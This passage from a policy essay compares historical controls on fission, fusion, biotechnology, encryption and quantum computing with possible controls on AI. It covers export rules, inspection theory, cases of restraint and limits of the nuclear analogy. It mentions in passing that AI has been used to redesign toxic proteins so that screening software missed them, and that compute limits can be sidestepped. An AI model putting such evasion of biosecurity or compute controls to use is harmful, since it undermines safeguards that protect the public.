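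Tritium is no use in a weapon without a fission bomb, so it would not give a non-nuclear state its first weapon. It could help a state with a small stock of fissile material to build more or stronger warheads. Most nuclear powers already have sources of tritium other than fusion plants. The United States, for example, makes tritium for its weapons in a civilian power reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee.

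### Whether export controls are enough

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections cover uranium, thorium and plutonium, along with equipment specially made for producing or using fissile material. A fusion plant without these materials falls outside the system, so the IAEA has no routine right to inspect it or count its tritium. Exporters' main lists of nuclear equipment also explicitly exclude fusion reactors and tritium, though tritium is on a separate dual-use list.

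In *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022), Hua, Desai and colleagues argue against amending the treaty. Anyone who wanted to misuse a fusion plant would have to change it significantly, they say, and export controls can deal with this by restricting the necessary equipment. An amendment would require agreement among governments that rarely agree on nuclear matters, and Hua and colleagues think the small benefit would not justify the effort. Two of the paper's authors worked for Helion, which has an interest in light regulation. Helion also plans to use deuterium and helium-3 as fuel, so its machines would not need the lithium blanket in which the later study found a risk.

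The main disagreement is over how much a plant would have to be modified. Ball and colleagues think an ARC-class plant might already have some of the necessary equipment, because it has to clean and monitor the liquid in its blanket. If so, an export licence offers less protection than Hua and colleagues suppose, since the seller would be delivering most of what a cheating country needed. Lashanlo adds that export controls do not cover tritium that a country breeds and uses at home. She wants IAEA inspections at large fusion plants, including checks on tritium, and suggests testing the methods at ITER.

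Export controls also apply mainly at the time of sale. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters of fission equipment made inspections a condition of their most sensitive sales. Without amending the treaty, exporters could likewise sell fusion plants only to buyers who let the IAEA check for uranium and thorium. The checks would be cheap because a fusion plant should contain almost none of either. This condition would not cover a country that built its own plant.

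The case for counting tritium is weaker. Inspectors would need new legal powers and much better measurements, and tritium mostly helps states that already have nuclear weapons. Checking for uranium and thorium addresses the more serious risk with far less effort.

### Licensing fusion plants

A fusion plant cannot melt down, because the reaction stops as soon as the plasma cools or touches the wall. Its main hazards are leaking tritium and parts that neutrons have made radioactive. In April 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion under its rules for radioactive materials, which also cover particle accelerators, rather than its rules for reactors. Its staff had recommended a hybrid system that could apply stricter rules to more dangerous designs. The commissioners chose the simpler option but told the staff to alert them to any design with much greater hazards.

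Congress wrote the same approach into law in July 2024, and the commission published a detailed proposed rule for comment in early 2026. About forty states license radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the commission, so most companies will deal mainly with state officials. Tennessee, where Type One Energy plans a fusion plant at a former coal station, adopted its own fusion rules in 2026 and has issued its first commercial licence.

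Britain made a similar choice in its Energy Act of 2023. Fusion plants there do not need the nuclear site licence that fission stations need, and the ordinary environmental and workplace safety regulators oversee them. The government hopes to have a prototype power station, STEP, running by 2040.

These rules make sense for safety and could save companies years of paperwork. But they are meant to protect workers and neighbours, so officials check for hazards such as tritium leaks, not for a hidden weapons programme. This matters little in the United States and Britain, which already have nuclear weapons. If other countries copy the rules and buy plants without accepting IAEA checks, the exporter's licensing review may be the only time anyone considers how the buyer could misuse the neutrons.

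## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Some controls on these technologies lasted for decades and others failed almost at once. In the table below, "time to effect" is the time from a working invention to its first large effect, and a lead lasts until rivals copy the technology or find a way to counter it.

| Technology | Advantage | Time to effect | How long a lead lasts | What is scarce | How visible the work is | Who builds it | Main control and result |
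|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Faster progress in many fields, cheap cyberattack | Months for cyberattack and AI research, perhaps decades for the whole economy | Months, judging by released models | Leading chips | Data centres are easy to see, the work inside is not | A few companies | Chip export controls; Chinese developers are still only months behind |
| Nuclear fission | A decisive weapon, electricity | Under seven years from discovery to bomb | Four years for the American monopoly | Fissile material | Reactors are easy to see, small enrichment plants are not | Mostly states | Inspections and supplier rules; nine states have the bomb |
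| Biological weapons | Mass harm, of little use in battle | Days after an attack | Unclear | Skill | Low | States, in secret | Treaty without inspectors; the Soviet Union broke it for almost 20 years |
| Recombinant DNA | A tool for medicine and industry | Five years from the method to bacterial insulin | Short, since scientists published | At first, skill and plasmids | Low until publication | Universities, then companies | Pause of 1974–75; nobody is known to have broken it |
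| Mirror life | None for most governments | At least a decade away, by the 2024 estimate | Nobody has it | Skill and money | Low | Nobody known | Voluntary halt; holding so far |
| Pathogen experiments | Knowledge of outbreaks | Weeks or months, if a virus escapes | Until publication | Secure laboratories, specialists | Low until publication | Mostly publicly funded laboratories | Conditions on grants; some projects stopped, private work can continue |
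| Biotechnology supply | Power to interrupt medicines | Weeks to months | Up to eight years to change manufacturer | Approved factories | Factories are easy to see, DNA orders are not | Contract manufacturers, DNA suppliers | DNA screening; 36 of 38 suppliers shipped a dangerous test order |
| Human enhancement | A few IQ points per selected child | About 25 years | Short, since other countries have clinics | Genetic data with test results | Low | Clinics and companies | Bans on edited pregnancies; three known births |
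| Encryption | Secrecy for its users | Immediate | Short, once the method is public | Nothing | Very low | Any skilled programmer | Export controls; a delay of several years for ordinary users |
| Quantum computing | Reading rivals' messages | Immediate, once a large machine exists | Until rivals change their encryption | Specialists and precise parts | Low | Companies and state laboratories | Export licences; little sign of slowing China |
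| Fusion | Electricity, neutrons that can make plutonium | 2030s at the earliest | Years, if buyers need the leader's parts | Tritium and lithium-6 | High | Companies and states | Export controls; untested on a working power station |

Only fission matches AI in the size of its possible effect on the balance of power. The evidence for fission's effect is stronger, since two bombs destroyed two cities, while AI's largest effects are still forecasts. But fission has few uses besides bombs and electricity, and each new nuclear state needed years to build its plants.

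Biotechnology as a whole comes closest to AI in breadth, because medicine, farming and industry all use it, but it is slow to take effect, as a new drug needs years of trials. Fusion would also be broad, since nearly everything needs electricity, but even slower. A code-breaking quantum computer would have an immediate effect, but only on one task. Encryption spread almost as widely as computers did, but it protects whoever uses it, so the leading country gained little power over the others. An escaped virus could kill millions within months, but no government would gain from that. Human enhancement might be as broad as AI if it worked well, but at present its effects are small and take a long time to appear.

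AI is unusual in combining breadth with speed. The size of its effect is uncertain and depends largely on how long AI keeps speeding up AI research.

### Why some technologies are hard to inspect

An arms control agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheats, but inspectors may also learn things that would help their own country in a war. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a technology determine how serious this problem is.

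Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed, where its owners deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A state that lets inspectors into a drone factory to check for armed drones also reveals how it makes motors and batteries for many other products.

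| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Few obstacles to agreement, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with little or limited inspection, as with warships |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Agreements with intrusive inspection, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" where most agreements fail, as with cyber weapons |

Rockets and satellites are good evidence for the theory because the United States and the Soviet Union managed to agree on limits for rockets but failed to do so for satellites. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so Washington wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets still used large open launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking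 for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

Satellites changed in the opposite direction. Early ones did only a few things, and American intelligence could usually tell which were military. Later, businesses and armed forces came to depend on them, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Relations between the superpowers also worsened in those years, but the two countries still signed a missile treaty in 1987.

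### Where the cases fit the theory

Fission fits this pattern well. A plant that makes fuel for power stations looks much like one that makes material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to tell which it is, but they learn little about the country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they did not raise the same worry about their army.

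Vaynman and Volpe's framework fits biological weapons badly. They give modern biological and chemical technology the same scores: hard to distinguish, of narrow military use and very common in civilian industry. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry among the technologies that states can inspect. This matches what happened to the two treaties, but identical scores cannot explain opposite results. The difference in the quantities inspectors have to track probably explains more. Politics mattered too, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

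The other cases vary:

- Recombinant DNA and pathogen experiments belong in the dead zone. Scientists and funders could still control the work in their own countries, because this did not require foreign inspectors.
- DNA supply belongs there too, but screening avoids the problem of disclosure. A supplier has to read the sequence anyway in order to make it.
- Mirror life would be easier to inspect than most biology. No laboratory needs a living mirror bacterium, so a complete mirror genome would itself be evidence of a violation.
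- Human enhancement uses ordinary clinics and medical devices, which makes military use hard to recognise. Few governments want an agreement on it anyway.
- Encryption is a clear dead-zone technology, since the same program protects a bank and an army.
- Quantum computing fits badly. It has few uses so far, which should make inspections tolerable, but a code-breaking machine is most valuable while nobody knows it exists.
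- Fusion should be easy, because most plants have no need for tonnes of uranium or thorium. No government has yet had a commercial plant to inspect.

AI looks like another dead-zone technology. The same model can write office software and search for ways into a rival's network, and both companies and armed forces use AI widely. But applying the theory to AI extends it beyond its data, which cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely improve weapons, such as electricity, as well as code-making and code-breaking. They note that including these would have made their theory look stronger, because no treaties limit them, although states had little to gain from such treaties.

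A chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example through special chips, separate networks or hidden marks in the software. Silos also made missiles easier to recognise, although the superpowers dug them to protect the missiles from attack. However, a government hiding a military system could leave out the mark. The chapter also says that AI lacks the chokepoints of technologies that need specialised factories, which is hard to reconcile with the chip industry's dependence on TSMC and ASML.

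Daley puts AI computing somewhere between missiles and biology. A cluster of thousands of chips uses a lot of power and is fairly visible, but it may run commercial, intelligence and military work side by side. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size. To check compliance, each side might ask for records of chip use and network traffic, which would also show how quickly the other could mobilise its computing power. The inspected state would then release less data, and its rival would become more suspicious and ask for more. Cryptographic methods might prove a run's size while revealing little else, but nobody has yet shown that they would work against a hostile state.

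Deciding how much inspection is enough is also a political question. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. According to Daley, neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspection.

### Four other explanations

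A chokepoint works best if every use of the technology consumes the scarce input. Each bomb needs its own plutonium or uranium, but a chip can train one model after another, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. This may be why controls on chips have gained less time than controls on fissile material. Encryption software had no scarce input, and its export rules eventually collapsed. But the halt on mirror life has held so far without a chokepoint, so one isn't always necessary.

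The few builders of a technology can agree more easily than many could. This helped the pause on recombinant DNA and the NSA's voluntary review of papers written by a few dozen cryptographers. It didn't help Szilard, because one laboratory, Joliot's, was enough to ruin his plan. The number of builders also tends to grow, as Genentech's insulin and the spread of open-weight AI models show.

Low military demand explains several of the successes, including Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and the halt on mirror life, though Soviet leaders wanted the weapons that Nixon gave up. Demand can also change, as it did when American protection made nuclear weapons less attractive to West Germany and Japan. Armed forces already want AI, and no ally can offer a substitute as easily as Washington offered nuclear protection.

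Controlling a technology is less necessary when a defence against it is available, even if the defence does not make the controls more effective. Post-quantum cryptography is the best example. Vaccines and software patches also help, but they often arrive after the first attack. Nobody has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, so states depend on deterrence.

None of the four factors explains every case. Demand for fission weapons was high and there was no good defence against them, yet they spread to far fewer states than Kennedy feared, partly because of scarce material, inspections and alliances. Mirror life has no physical chokepoint, but it offers so little benefit that hardly anyone loses much by forgoing it.

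### The problem of few and famous cases

The table's eleven rows are too few to tell these explanations apart. Five yes-or-no factors, counting the dead zone as one, can combine in 32 ways, so at least 21 combinations are missing. The cases are also not independent. Paul Berg called for a moratorium on gene-edited babies 45 years after his letter on recombinant DNA, and governments modelled the chemical weapons inspectorate on the nuclear one.

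The cases are also famous, often because something went wrong. If a ministry drops a project at the planning stage, there is no treaty to study and perhaps no public record. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has been collecting such cases. Maas says his list has about 160 candidates, many of which need further study. He describes some of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022):

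- Edward Teller's idea for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima
- radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned
- nuclear-powered aircraft, which were too costly and risky
- OGAS, a planned Soviet computer network that officials cancelled
- most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered

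Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that exist and assume that the others would never have worked. The list helps correct this, but it mixes very different decisions. Teller's bomb would have been far too large for any sensible target, so giving it up was almost no sacrifice. The abandoned nuclear programmes are much better evidence of restraint, since other states had shown that the bomb worked and was worth having.

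AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* sets a stricter test for what it calls resisted temptations. Concern about harm must have outweighed a strong incentive, and the harm must not have been an imminent threat to the people making the decision. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons would probably fail this test because it also served American interests.

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) discusses three cases that might pass this test. Cooling the planet by scattering particles in the upper atmosphere could be worth $1–10 trillion a year, but scientists and activists have largely prevented even small experiments. Safety rules have made American nuclear power stations about ten times as expensive to build. During the Covid pandemic, researchers did not deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine until several vaccines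 had been approved by ordinary methods, although doing so earlier might have saved many thousands of lives.

In these cases, social norms held back technologies with very large benefits. Regulators sometimes supported the norms, since they get more blame for a disaster than credit for a success. But the benefits of these technologies would have gone mostly to the public. Korzekwa considers this the main reason for doubt, because it is unclear whether any single company or government was strongly tempted to pursue the technologies. AI companies can sell what they build, so they have a much more direct incentive to continue.

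Norms can also change quickly. Research on cooling the planet was nearly taboo until the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that rules can prevent an invention more easily than they can stop it from spreading, because copying is easier than inventing. Mirror life and encryption support this, but fission does not, since nobody prevented the bomb and controls on its spread worked fairly well. The bomb's spread was easier to control than encryption's because building a bomb from a copied design still takes fissile material, whereas running a copied encryption program takes only a computer.

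The history of these technologies gives only modest hope that AI will be restrained. Verfassungsblog lists three features that made technologies easier to abandon: slow development toward an uncertain reward with no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. AI has many competing developers and has had profitable products at every stage. Of the three features, public dislike is the most likely to change.

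### Lessons for AI and the limits of analogy

Wasil and colleagues compared agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports to draw lessons for AI. They consider verification essential, and suggest on-site inspections, continuous monitoring, and chips that would automatically report unauthorised use. They also recommend sharing the benefits of AI with states that join, as the nuclear and chemical agencies share peaceful technology. A wide agreement could reserve seats for the leading AI powers, while one between only the United States and China could borrow from the treaties that limited nuclear missiles.

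Much depends on the voting rules in these agreements. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot refuse a challenge inspection, and the executive council can stop one only by a three-quarters majority of its 41 members. The Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions by consensus and has no procedure for expelling a member.

The lesson on verification is sound, but it should not be taken to mean that more inspection always works better. Foreign experts who toured Soviet biological sites in 1991 could prove little, while inspectors with broad powers in Iraq discovered a great deal. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) treats verification as a matter of degree, which allows a better comparison than asking whether a treaty has inspectors.

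Many critics reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons altogether. AI is mostly software, improves quickly and comes from private companies, and governments do not agree about its dangers the way they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls treating AI as a class of weapons to count and cap a category error, and describes it as a general-purpose technology over which states compete through chips, factories and talent.

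Hatz answers that the nuclear analogy can be useful without a close match. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people anticipate what may fail, and leads them to take bold proposals seriously because governments once considered similar ones. Of the authors she reviews, Baker argues that inspectors could check limits on AI if they concentrated on chips. Sastry and colleagues agree that chips are the best thing to control, but note that chips give off no radiation to detect, and that nothing in nuclear history resembles releasing a trained model for anyone to download.

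Hatz's defence makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, because both similarities and differences count as lessons. That is fine for finding ideas, but it is a poor reason to expect a particular institution to work. She also repeats warnings from the works she reviews that the atomic bomb is a single case and that we can never know from history what would have happened otherwise.

Choosing another comparison doesn't remove the difficulty. In *No True Scotland*, on his blog criticalmaas, Maas refers to "reference class tennis", in which one person compares AI to electricity, another to nuclear weapons, and each dismisses the other's example. He would rather consider many historical cases and argue about how much each one proves. The better comparison for AI depends on the question. Encryption is a good guide to what happens after a developer publishes a model, while fissile material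 is a better guide to controlling AI chips.

### When AI speeds up the other fields

AI has already changed several of the other cases. People have used it to factor larger RSA numbers, redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed them, and find more efficient circuits for a quantum attack. Fusion could in turn affect AI by one day powering data centres.

AI helps most where the obstacle is a calculation, a design or a search. It helps much less with physical work such as pouring concrete for a reactor, and it does nothing to shorten the time a child takes to grow up. Controls that depend on fissile material should therefore last longer than controls that depend on a problem being hard to solve. Biology is in between. The trial with 153 novices found little benefit from AI in the laboratory, but it used models from mid-2025.

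Many controls also change far more slowly than AI does. Between July and mid-November 2026, while the new American policy on dangerous biological research still lacked its guidance, OpenAI's models went from failing Britain's hardest cyber test to passing it every time. Replacing American encryption and negotiating how to verify the ban on biological weapons will take years longer. These timetables might have been reasonable if the threats had grown slowly. The repair of the DNA screening software shows that controls can be revised faster.

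AI may also make other technologies harder to inspect. Kreps and colleagues include Vaynman and Volpe's example of a cargo ship that AI can steer without a crew, which would still look like any other cargo ship if someone added missile launchers. Warships have been among the easier weapons to limit because outsiders could recognise them, so AI could push them towards the dead zone. Better AI can also help inspectors find hidden activity, but Daley points out that the same analysis can extract unrelated secrets from the data they collect, which gives states another reason to refuse inspections.

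James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects nuclear deterrence between large states to survive advanced AI. He worries more that AI will help small groups and individuals make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Treaties between governments do little about such people, and one company's decision can change their capabilities. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* warns that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can write rules, because releasing a model may affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

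Controls on AI can go out of date in the same way. A limit on the computing power used for training depends on that power indicating what the finished model can do. Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same computing power, and Daley notes that reasoning models can gain abilities from extra computing after training. A developer could therefore obey the limit and still build the kind of model it was meant to prevent.
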